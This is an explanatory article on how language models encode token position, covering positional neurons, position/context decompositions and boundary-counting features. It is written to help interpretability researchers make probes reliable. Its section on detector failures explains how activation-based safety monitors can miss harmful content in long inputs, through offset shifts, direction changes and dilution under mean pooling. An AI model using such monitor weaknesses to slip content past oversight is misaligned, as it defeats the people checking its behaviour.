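# Position-bound computation in language models and what it means for tracking features

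## Position, context and features inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Some of its computation depends on a word's position as well as the word itself, such as how much text comes before it, how far it is from the last line break, and whether it ends the prompt. A signal inside the network is position-bound if it varies with these factors even when the content stays the same. This matters mainly for interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, and for the safety tools based on it. Researchers often use short texts to establish what a signal means, and developers may then rely on it in documents and conversations thousands of times longer. The signal doesn't always keep its meaning in the longer text, and when it doesn't, the right fix depends on what failed.

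### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the input it looks up a vector, a list of numbers: 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, an early and much-studied model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. That vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream. A stack of layers then works on the stream, 12 in that GPT-2 and 32 in that Llama 2. No layer overwrites what it finds; each adds something. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as two additions, one for each of the two blocks that make up a layer:

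x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Apart from some rescaling, the vector after the last block is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks added.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads turns a token's vector into a query and the vectors of all the tokens in view into keys and values. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token receives the weighted average of the values. In the models relevant here, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so token 5 draws only on tokens 1 to 5. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Its inner units are the neurons, and each neuron's activation is one number per token.

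*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's computation to parallel rivers, one per token, connected only by attention. So if a feed-forward neuron fires only at token 50, that token's stream must already differ from the stream at token 49, and the difference must have come from either the starting vector or an attention head.

### How order enters

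Attention on its own does not account for token order. Shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the query and keys unchanged, so attention produces the same average. Designers therefore usually add information about order separately.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 encode position with a learned table that has one vector for each absolute position. The model adds this vector to the token's vector before the first layer, so position information is in the residual stream from the start and any later component can use it. The table has a fixed length, so the model has no vector to add for positions past its last row.

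Most newer models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the stream and acts inside attention instead. The model takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats every pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's index. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so turning both by the same extra amount changes nothing. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, state the property for a query q at position m and a key k at position n, with R for the rotation:

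(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

Position affects the attention score only through the distance between the query and the key. A query at token 105 and a key at token 103 get the same score as they would at tokens 5 and 3, provided the vectors q and k are unchanged.

In theory, a rotary model has no access to absolute position, but in practice it has some, in large part because of the causal mask. The clearest evidence comes from models with no position encoding at all. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their encoding. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 13.05 with learned position vectors and 13.10 with no encoding. The team then trained a small classifier to predict each token's index from the model's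 activations. For the model without encodings, the predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers they were about as accurate as for the model with position vectors. The model also used this information. When the researchers shuffled the text before a token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. These results depend on the causal mask. A bidirectional model, which has no such mask, stayed at a perplexity of 147 without encodings, compared with about 4 for the same design with them.

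Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the mask lets each token count its predecessors. For example, suppose an attention head attends evenly to every token in view, and the first token carries a marker value of 1 while the rest carry 0. The average at token i is then 1/i, which is a half at token 2 and a thousandth at token 1,000. The values at neighbouring positions get closer together as i grows, which fits the observation that the classifier was more precise near the start of a text than later on. Training may not be necessary for this. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a classifier could recover position from a randomly initialised, frozen network that received random vectors as input.

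Rotary models have the same mask, so the softmax at a late token divides by a sum of more terms than at an early one. The attention weights therefore depend on the index even where the scores do not. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention absolute position explains after accounting for the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extra share of variance was about 0.30 for the first five tokens, 0.016 for tokens 25 to 50 and 0.003 beyond token 200. Another part of the effect comes through the residual stream, some of it from the start-of-text marker that this model puts before every input. The marker is an "attention sink", meaning that it receives a large share of the attention from later tokens. The texts were only 256 tokens long, and a small average effect on attention does not rule out a readable position signal in the residual stream.

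Many models now mix local layers, in which a token attends only to its recent neighbours, with global layers, in which it attends to the whole context. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of eleven leading open-weight models that *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares as of September 2026, has 60 local (sliding-window) layers and 10 global ones. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these hybrids, including Kimi K3, use no position encoding in their global layers. It cites earlier work that recovered absolute position from the activations of models with global attention in every layer, but could not do so for such hybrids.

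Dawes and colleagues instead find a trace of recency. If a local layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, two adjacent tokens share 63 of the 64 terms in their averages, and two tokens more than a window apart share none, so nearby streams resemble each other. A global layer that averages over all tokens so far loses this trace quickly, because at token 1,000 the average shares 99% of its terms with the average ten tokens back. A position effect in GPT-2 may therefore be absent from a 2026 model, or present in a different form.

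### Features, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as French text, an open bracket, or a request for help with a crime. Most of this research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Researchers can then measure the feature by projection, taking the dot product of the activation with a vector w along that direction to get a single number. Neurons would be more convenient units, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

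A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo the packing. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers name an entry after looking at the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the method had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The dictionary depends on the activations used to train the SAE, and therefore on the length of the texts they came from.

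A probe is a small classifier, in the simplest case a direction w and a threshold, trained on labelled activations to tell inputs with a property from inputs without it. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) uses prompts that list 20 boxes with an object in each, and trains a linear probe at layer 15 to predict a given box's place in the list, from 1 to 20. The probe's accuracy was 94.8% in a small model with rotary encoding in every layer and 82.7% in a matched model with rotary encoding in the local layers only. A probe for the object in the box scored about 99% in both models, so the choice of encoding affected how well position could be read but not how well the object could.

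In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether the output changes. A probe cannot test this, since an activation may contain information that has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Researchers who add the same vector at every token also assume that the direction means the same thing at each one.

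### Four meanings of "position"

In a 300-token prompt with no line breaks, the token at index 300 is also the last token, comes about 300 tokens after the nearest boundary, and can attend to 300 tokens. A neuron that fires on this token could be responding to any of these four properties, and a detector that fails there could be failing because of any of them. Simply lengthening the input will not separate them, because they usually all change together.

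| Meaning | Example | A way to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Token position (index from the start) | the 300th token | keep the text and start the numbering at 101 |
| Distance from a boundary | 40 tokens after a line break | swap an earlier token for a line break |
| Slot in the prompt | the last token of the user's message | compare it with an ordinary token at the same index |
| Context length (amount of preceding text) | 300 tokens in view | hide the earliest 200 tokens from attention |

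A token's index and its context length are the hardest pair to separate. With a causal mask and full attention they are the same number, and only an artificial change such as renumbering the positions can make them differ. In a purely rotary model even renumbering has no effect, because the formula above keeps only distances. Any apparent effect of the index in such a model must come from the amount or content of the text the token can attend to. A sliding window limits how far back a token can attend in one layer, but information from further back can still reach it, because each additional layer extends the range by another window.

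Under a causal mask, later tokens cannot affect a token's activation, so being last cannot by itself change it. When the last token of a prompt behaves differently, either it is a special kind of token, such as an end-of-turn marker, or the earlier text already indicates that the prompt is over. Often "last token" just means the position where the researcher chose to read the activation.

The effects of absolute position and distance are also hard to separate statistically. Ruscio and colleagues point out that the query's position, the key's position and the distance between them are linearly dependent, so any two determine the third. A regression that fits distance with a straight line will wrongly attribute some of the effect of distance to absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues therefore gave each distance its own free parameter before attributing any effect to absolute position.

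### Splitting an activation into position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, have a simple way to separate what an activation owes to its index from what it owes to its text. Run many texts of equal length through a model and pick one layer. Write h(c, t) for the activation in text c at token position t. Then

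h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + rem(c, t)

where

- μ is the average of h over all texts and all positions,
- pos(t) is the average of h over all texts at position t, minus μ,
- ctx(c) is the average of h over all positions in text c, minus μ,
- rem(c, t) is the remainder, h(c, t) − μ − pos(t) − ctx(c).

This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance, with position and context as the factors. The remainder holds whatever is specific to a particular text at a particular position, including which token appears there. Song and Zhong call this remainder "not negligible" but did not study it closely.

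The position part can be large. Song and Zhong measured its size relative to the centred activations on texts of 512 tokens, leaving out the first token because it distorts the averages. In GPT-2 it was 0.76 to 0.84, averaged over layers. In Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, it was 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the kind of text. One would expect this difference because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream and Llama 2 does not, though the two models differ in many other ways. In both, the position part lay in a small subspace of around ten dimensions.

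Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, use a version with two parts, the average at each position and a "semantic vector" that combines the context part with the remainder. They used it to trace how the position signal forms in variants of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After one layer, only the first four or so tokens had distinct position vectors; by the seventh, tokens throughout the text had them. The early tokens act as anchors. Deleting their position vectors from attention roughly doubled the perplexity of the rotary variant, from 6.06 to 12.28, and raised that of the variant without encodings from 7.56 to over 1,000. Deleting the semantic vectors of those tokens had little effect.

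Dong and colleagues also ran the models on text longer than their training length of 2,048 tokens. In the variants that failed on longer text, the position vectors beyond that length differed from all those within it. Perplexity on books was above 1,000 at 4,096 tokens for both the plain rotary variant and the variant without position encodings. If a feature detector is built from short inputs, the position part of an activation on a long input may therefore lie outside the range of those inputs.

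### Three ways a detector can fail

Suppose a probe projects activations onto a direction w and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Context A contains the concept it should detect and context B does not. At any position t, the gap between their scores is

w · [ctx(A) − ctx(B)] + w · [rem(A, t) − rem(B, t)]

The global mean and the position part cancel in the difference between the two scores, so only the remainder can change that difference. Position alone can only raise or lower both scores by the same amount. Two small tables of projections show the consequences.

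| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 2 |
| Context B | 2 | 0 |

The global mean is 2. The position part is +1 at position 1 and −1 at position 2, and the context part is +1 for A and −1 for B. These add up exactly to all four entries, so the remainder is zero everywhere. A detector built at position 1 would have a threshold of 3, between the scores of 4 and 2. At position 2 that threshold misses A, which scores 2. But A still scores 2 points higher than B, so a threshold of 1 separates them. In an **offset shift** like this one, the scores move with position but the direction still separates A from B, so a new threshold fixes the detector. Subtracting the average score at each position also fixes it, because A then scores +1 and B −1 at both positions, and a threshold of zero works at both.

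The size of the shift is w · pos(t), so a direction perpendicular to the position vectors would not be affected. Song and Zhong report that position and context vectors are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with cosine similarities of about 0.04 to 0.05. In Llama 2 the figures are 0.19 to 0.32, so a detector there has less protection than the small position component might suggest. Song and Zhong's context vectors mostly track a document's topic, and a safety probe's direction could overlap more or less with the position vectors than these do.

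Now let the concept be visible at position 1 only.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 4 | 0 |
| Context B | 0 | 0 |

The global mean is 1, and the position and context parts are +1 and −1 as before. But their sum is now 3 for context A at position 1, where the entry is 4, and 1 at position 2, where the entry is 0. The remainder at positions 1 and 2 is +1 and −1 for A, and −1 and +1 for B. Both contexts have the same score at position 2, so no threshold there can separate them. Subtracting the average at each position leaves +2 for A and −2 for B at position 1, but 0 for both at position 2. This is a **direction change**: w no longer separates the classes, and someone has to retrain the probe on activations from the new position. Retraining also shows whether the concept has moved to another direction or can't be read at that token, which the table doesn't show.

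The old direction can still separate A from B when the remainder is not zero. If A's score fell from 4 to 1 while B's stayed at zero, the gap would shrink, but A would still score higher than B along that direction, and a lower threshold would separate them. In practice, this case belongs with offset shift.

AUROC, the usual summary statistic, can hide the difference. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%. Computed over both positions together, AUROC is 87.5% when A scores 4 and 2 and B scores 2 and 0, and 75% when A scores 4 and 0 and B scores 0 at both. Both figures suggest moderate damage. Computed separately for each position, AUROC is 100% at both positions in the first case, but in the second case it is 100% at the first position and 50% at the second.

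A monitor usually combines the scores of all the tokens in an input into one verdict, a step that neither table covers. The rule for combining them can produce a wrong verdict even when every score is sound, which is a **pooling failure**. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful passage score 4 each and all other tokens score 0. The mean is 2 in an input of 20 tokens but 0.04 in an input of 1,000, so a threshold of 1 misses the passage in the longer input. The cause is dilution, the fall in the passage's share of the input as other text is added around it. Taking the maximum instead of the mean avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each harmless token independently has one chance in 10,000 of crossing the threshold, a harmless input of 100 tokens sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens does so almost always.

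Every later case is an offset shift, a direction change, a pooling failure or a mixture of these, since a single long input can produce all three. A direction change takes far more work to fix than the other two, because finding a new direction requires new training data from every range of positions where the old one has stopped working. An offset shift can be fixed with a new threshold, which requires a modest set of labelled examples at the new positions, and a pooling failure can be fixed with a new pooling rule, without changing the probe.

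## Neurons that fire at fixed token positions

The most literal kind of position-bound computation is a neuron that activates at certain positions regardless of the text. Early examples come from machine translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 small LSTM networks on United Nations documents, most of them to translate from English, and ranked each network's neurons by how closely they matched neurons in the others. LSTMs are an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and has no position encoding. In an English–Spanish model, a word's place in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in one top-ranked neuron and 88% in another, while the word itself explained 10% and 8%. In the ranking that required a match in every other model, position explained more than 60% of the variance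 in eight of the top ten neurons. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can carry position because it is simple, whereas information about the current word is spread over many.

### The search in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for position neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, OPT has learned position vectors. Its neurons use the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative value into exactly zero, so "active" means "not zero". The search began when Voita and colleagues were counting neurons that never fired and noticed some that fired only at the first few positions, in every kind of text.

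They ran the models on full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. For each neuron they recorded f(p), the share of texts in which it was active at position p, and f, its overall share of active tokens. They then calculated the mutual information between being active and position:

I = (1/T) Σ [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

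The sum runs over all T = 2,048 positions. The result measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active, and it is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69 nats, for a neuron that is always active on one fixed half of the positions and never on the other half. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05, but they don't state the base of the logarithm.

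A neuron can score high because it responds to content rather than position. For example, if code files usually open with a licence notice, a neuron that responds to licence notices will score high on code. Comparing different kinds of text helps rule this out, because a neuron that is active over the same range of positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code is unlikely to be responding to their wording.

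Voita and colleagues sorted the positional neurons by the shape of f(p).

| Type | How often the neuron is active along the text |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | switches back and forth between active and inactive ranges |
| Two-sided | always active in some ranges and never in others, usually with one switch at a certain position |
| One-sided | reaches only one of the two extremes; outside that range the text matters too |
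| Other | varies strongly with position but never settles at "always" or "never" |

Each type has a strong and a weak version. In a strong neuron of the first three types, the frequency in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1, while in a weak one it is only close to those values. For the last type, "strong" means the frequency at one position is easy to predict from the frequencies at neighbouring positions.

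The neatest example is a group of ten strong oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model. Their active ranges have nearly the same pattern, shifted along the text by different amounts. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. A repeating pattern can't identify a position alone because it recurs along the text. But the model also has many two-sided neurons that mark wider ranges, and Voita and colleagues conclude that the combination lets the model determine absolute position rather accurately.

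Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, two-sided neurons disappear as well and one-sided neurons become more common. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models rely less on absolute position, even though every OPT model receives position vectors. They may be right, but a search over single neurons can't establish it, because a larger model could hold the same information in combinations of neurons, none of which would stand out individually. They also only recorded activations, and did not switch off positional neurons to see what the model loses.

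### What the 0.05 cut-off misses

Three invented neurons show how the criterion behaves on texts of 2,048 tokens.

Suppose the first neuron is active on 60% of tokens in the first half of every text and 40% in the second half, so f is 0.5. Each position in the first half contributes 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020. Each position in the second half contributes the same amount by symmetry, so the mutual information is 0.020 nats.

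The other two neurons fire at each of the first k positions and nowhere else. Their f(p) is always 1 or 0, so the formula reduces to −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), with f = k/2,048. This gives 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.055 for k = 20 and 0.0147 + 0.0024 = 0.017 for k = 5.

| Neuron | Mutual information | Above 0.05? | Variance explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| active on 60% of tokens, then 40% | 0.020 | no | 4% |
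| fires only on the first 20 positions | 0.055 | yes | 100% |
| fires only on the first 5 positions | 0.017 | no | 100% |

The third neuron depends only on position, yet it scores lower than the first, which position barely affects. Any cut-off low enough to catch the third would also let in the first. The third scores low because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether a neuron fires, which is very small for a neuron that is almost always off. A neuron that fires only at the start of a text must fire at 18 or more positions to pass the cut-off, or 12 or more if the logarithm is to base 2. The three verdicts in the table are the same in either base. The limit also applies to neurons that are almost always on, so one that is active everywhere except at the first five positions scores 0.017 too.

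So the criterion finds neurons that divide the text into large ranges, but it can miss the kind that prompted the search, which fire only at the first few positions. A count of positional neurons made this way is a lower bound. It also depends on the length of the texts, even when the neurons behave the same way. On 512-token texts, a neuron that fires on the first 5 positions has the same f as one that fires on the first 20 of 2,048, so it scores 0.055 and passes.

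This also affects comparisons between model sizes. Voita and colleagues found that neurons in the early layers of larger OPT models fire less often, and any neuron active on less than about 0.9% of tokens fails the test even if position determines it completely. This probably doesn't explain the missing oscillatory neurons. The ten in the small model must cover about 205 positions each on average, and a neuron active at exactly 205 positions scores 0.33. But larger models could have more neurons that are active at only a few positions than the search found.

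The last column of the table shows the share of each neuron's variance that position explains, the measure Bau and colleagues applied to their translation models. The share is 100% for both early-firing neurons and 4% for the first neuron, which is the order one would want. Chance firing hardly raises the score, since a neuron that fired once in 5 million tokens would score about 0.04%. A new search could use this measure alongside mutual information with almost no extra computation.

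### Models without position vectors, and the effect of longer training

Voita and colleagues tested whether positional neurons are a by-product of the position vectors that OPT adds to the residual stream. They trained two 125-million-parameter models on the same 3 billion tokens of web text, one with position vectors and one with no position encoding. They suspected that the models of Haviv and colleagues used positional neurons to keep track of position.

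The model without positional encoding developed many strong positional neurons, but none were oscillatory. Most of its position information seems to be whether a token comes before or after a certain point. This fits Haviv and colleagues' conjecture about counting. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum is high enough. If the only available signal is a quantity that falls steadily along the text, such as 1/i at token i, one neuron can separate early tokens from late ones, but a later layer has to combine two such neurons to pick out a band in the middle. Learned position vectors don't have this limit because their entries can rise and fall along the text.

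Training time may also be part of the explanation. Voita and colleagues examined the model with position vectors after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. It had very strong positional neurons at all three points but oscillatory ones only at the last. The model without encoding also trained for 300,000 batches, and it might have developed oscillatory neurons with more training. Likewise, the 13- and 66-billion-parameter models may lack oscillatory neurons because they don't need them or because they would need longer training to form them. Voita and colleagues compared training lengths only at 125 million parameters.

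It is also unclear whether the neurons in ordinary OPT models track the position index or the context length, but the model without positional encoding shows that context length is enough to produce at least some of the patterns.

### The same kind of neuron in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found position neurons while studying which neurons recur when the same model is retrained from a different random start. They compared five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They counted a neuron as universal if its activations over 100 million tokens correlated with those of some neuron in each of the other versions, with an average correlation 0.5 above a baseline built from randomly mixed neurons. In one GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this criterion.

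Following Voita and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues computed the mutual information between neuron activation and token position. They found neurons with a variety of positional patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. Some of these neurons are universal, meaning they recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues find it a little surprising that position neurons exist, because GPT-2 could have learned to put the same information directly into its position vectors.

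It's not clear how much GPT-2 depends on position neurons. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, set the outputs of all universal neurons, about 5% of the total, to zero in five GPT-2 small models. The models' predictions changed substantially, whereas removing all the other neurons changed them very little. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, one of the layers where Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons. But the early layers also contain many universal neurons that respond to a single word, and Nandan and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds separately.

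### No repeat in rotary models so far

All of these results come from models with learned position vectors or no position encoding, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the neuron search in a rotary language model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) notes that Voita and colleagues analysed only absolute encodings, and lists how models use position encodings as an open question. Gurnee and colleagues included a rotary model, Pythia-160M, in their comparison of training runs but report no position neurons for it. Nandan and colleagues used only GPT-2 small.

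The formula could be applied to other models without much computing power, since Voita and colleagues needed only one GPU even for the 66-billion-parameter model. It also doesn't depend on how a model encodes position. For models whose activation functions rarely give exact zeros, it would need either a new definition of "active" or a version that works with graded values. Tracing where a neuron's position signal comes from would be harder. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) predicts neurons' behaviour from a simplified account of attention, and explains why this approach does not carry over easily to rotary models. In a rotary model, the ratio of the attention paid to two tokens might change with position even when the query vector stays the same, and a preliminary look at Pythia models did not rule this out.

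The closest result for models with rotary position encodings concerns entries of the residual stream, called channels, rather than feed-forward neurons. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) averaged each of several models' residual streams over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and looked for channels whose average rises or falls steadily along the text. They found such channels in most layers, both in rotary models such as Mistral-7B and in models with other position encodings or none. After altering the causal mask and the position encoding separately, they attributed the channels mainly to the mask.

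Yu and colleagues also have causal evidence, which the neuron studies lack. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key–value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Subtracting a fixed amount from channel 213 at the tokens of a chosen pair made the model attend to that pair much more. So at least one position-dependent channel in a rotary model affects which tokens the model attends to.

This only partly makes up for the missing search. Yu and colleagues looked only for steady trends, so they would have excluded an oscillating channel. They also discarded the first 30 tokens, where activations are often extremely large. But Ruscio and colleagues measured the largest effect of absolute position on attention in those early tokens, and the 0.05 cut-off is least reliable there. Anyone who repeats Voita and colleagues' search in a rotary model will probably miss much of the effect unless they treat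 the early positions separately.

Studying single neurons may miss the position signal. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the one direction that best predicts position from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B, the effect of absolute position on attention fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they switched off 52 randomly chosen attention heads. This suggests that the signal is spread over many directions, although a neuron could still combine several of them. If the causal mask is the main source of the signal, rotary models should have more threshold-like neurons, as in the model without position encoding, than oscillatory ones. Results from encoders, which have no causal mask, support this premise. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes explained at most 32% of the variation in absolute position in a six-layer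 rotary encoder, but 99% in the first two layers when the encoder used absolute position vectors.

### Descriptions based on top-activating text

Researchers can't inspect millions of neurons by hand, so they often automate the task of describing them. A program collects the passages on which a neuron is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. This works for a neuron that responds to Canadian place names, but the passages for a neuron that fires between positions 500 and 700 share only that range of token positions, which the excerpts normally don't show. The language model may find no pattern, or it may describe a coincidental similarity among a dozen unrelated excerpts.

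A neuron that fires only on the first few positions is more misleading, because the starts of texts resemble each other. If the sample consists of whole documents, the top passages will be full of titles, bylines and licence notices, and "titles and headings" will look like a good description. That description will also predict the neuron's activity on new whole documents. It fails when a title appears at position 900, where the neuron does not fire, or when a text begins in the middle of a sentence, where the neuron fires anyway.

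Fixed lists of candidate explanations can also miss position neurons. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests with yes-or-no labels taken from the text, such as whether a token contains a digit or is a plural noun. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance the label explained. If digits are equally common throughout a text, the digit label explains none of a pure position neuron's variance, and neither does any other label unrelated to position. Such a neuron fails all the tests and looks uninterpretable, so Gurnee and colleagues needed a separate test for position.

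Another common method, looking at which words a neuron makes more likely as the next token, doesn't help much either. Voita and colleagues report that the outputs of strong positional neurons don't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of words.

The program can easily fix this by printing the token position next to each excerpt and running the same passage at positions 10, 100 and 1,000 before accepting a description. The sampled texts also have to be long enough, because a neuron that fires only after position 1,000 looks dead in texts of 200 tokens.

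One-sided neurons need this check most because their descriptions can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a neuron never fires before position 500 and responds to insults after that. "Insults" accurately summarizes its top passages, but a probe that relied on this neuron would separate insulting from polite text at position 800 and not at position 300. This is a direction change, in the previous section's terms. A strong two-sided neuron is less harmful to a probe. If its activation at a given position is the same in every text, it adds the same vector to the residual stream there, so it can cause at most an offset shift at that layer.

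## Features that count distance from a boundary

The neurons in the previous section track a token's index, which only increases. Models also need counts that reset, such as the number of characters since the last line break. The most detailed account of such a count is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line ends in text wrapped to a fixed width, which is common in emails, court rulings and source code.

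### Ten features for one count

Tokens don't show how many characters they contain, so the model has to work out line lengths. Suppose a text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "aluminum.", which needs ten characters including the space before it, the line has to break first, whereas "tin" would fit. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

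The researchers searched for features that track the character count in a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. They averaged each feature's activation at each character count. Ten features had averages that rose and fell smoothly along the line. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for later parts of the line cover wider ranges. For most character counts, two of the ten features are active.

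These ten features lie along a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In order of count, the averages trace a twisting curve, the "manifold" of the paper's title, which is roughly a helix in the first three dimensions. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

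The model represents the count along a curve, which is a compromise between a straight line and 150 perpendicular directions. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would have to give some of them very long vectors, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the residual stream. The curve causes some interference. Directions for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart point partly away from each other, and those further apart still are partly aligned again. A linear probe can still predict the count with an R² of 0.985. The count is approximate, and probes that choose among the 150 values have a typical error of about five characters.

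Two experiments show that the model uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the curve's subspace to zero in one early layer, which had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they took the line that had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line, though they made the change only within the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens.

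### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line-break token, Haiku represents the width of the finished line on a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The current token therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. The cosine similarity between count and width directions is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 at the right offset after the head applies its matrices. The need for attention to peak near the boundary is a second reason for a curve. On a straight line, the dot product would multiply the count by the width, so it would keep growing as the count increased and never peak there.

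One boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different rotations. Later features compare the number of remaining characters with the length of the likely next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat decision boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a decision boundary built from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

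Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Early in a line they attend to the last line break, and later they spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of tokens, which they convert to characters using the average token length and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. The count depends on which token the heads treat as the start of the line. Some of them also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect, and the exceptions mostly looked like code or delimiters. So the features track the model's estimate of the distance, which can be wrong if the heads count from the wrong token.

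Other models form similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also predicted at most 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The best layers ranged from 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. Because T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, the number of characters remaining was always about 150 minus the count, so the test can't show whether a feature tracks the count or the characters remaining.

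In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its counting curve closer to an ideal helix, without any training on its predictions. The average line-break error for line widths up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Copying the sharper representation back into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else as well.

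### Why one quantity looks like many features

A single direction can't follow a curve, so an SAE can reconstruct one most sparsely by placing directions at intervals along the curve and combining the nearest ones. Each direction is a separate entry in the dictionary, active over its own range of counts.

Suppose one feature's activation rises evenly from zero at 35 characters to a peak of 1 at 45 and falls back to zero at 55, and the next feature's does the same between 45 and 65.

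| Character count | Feature peaking at 45 | Feature peaking at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

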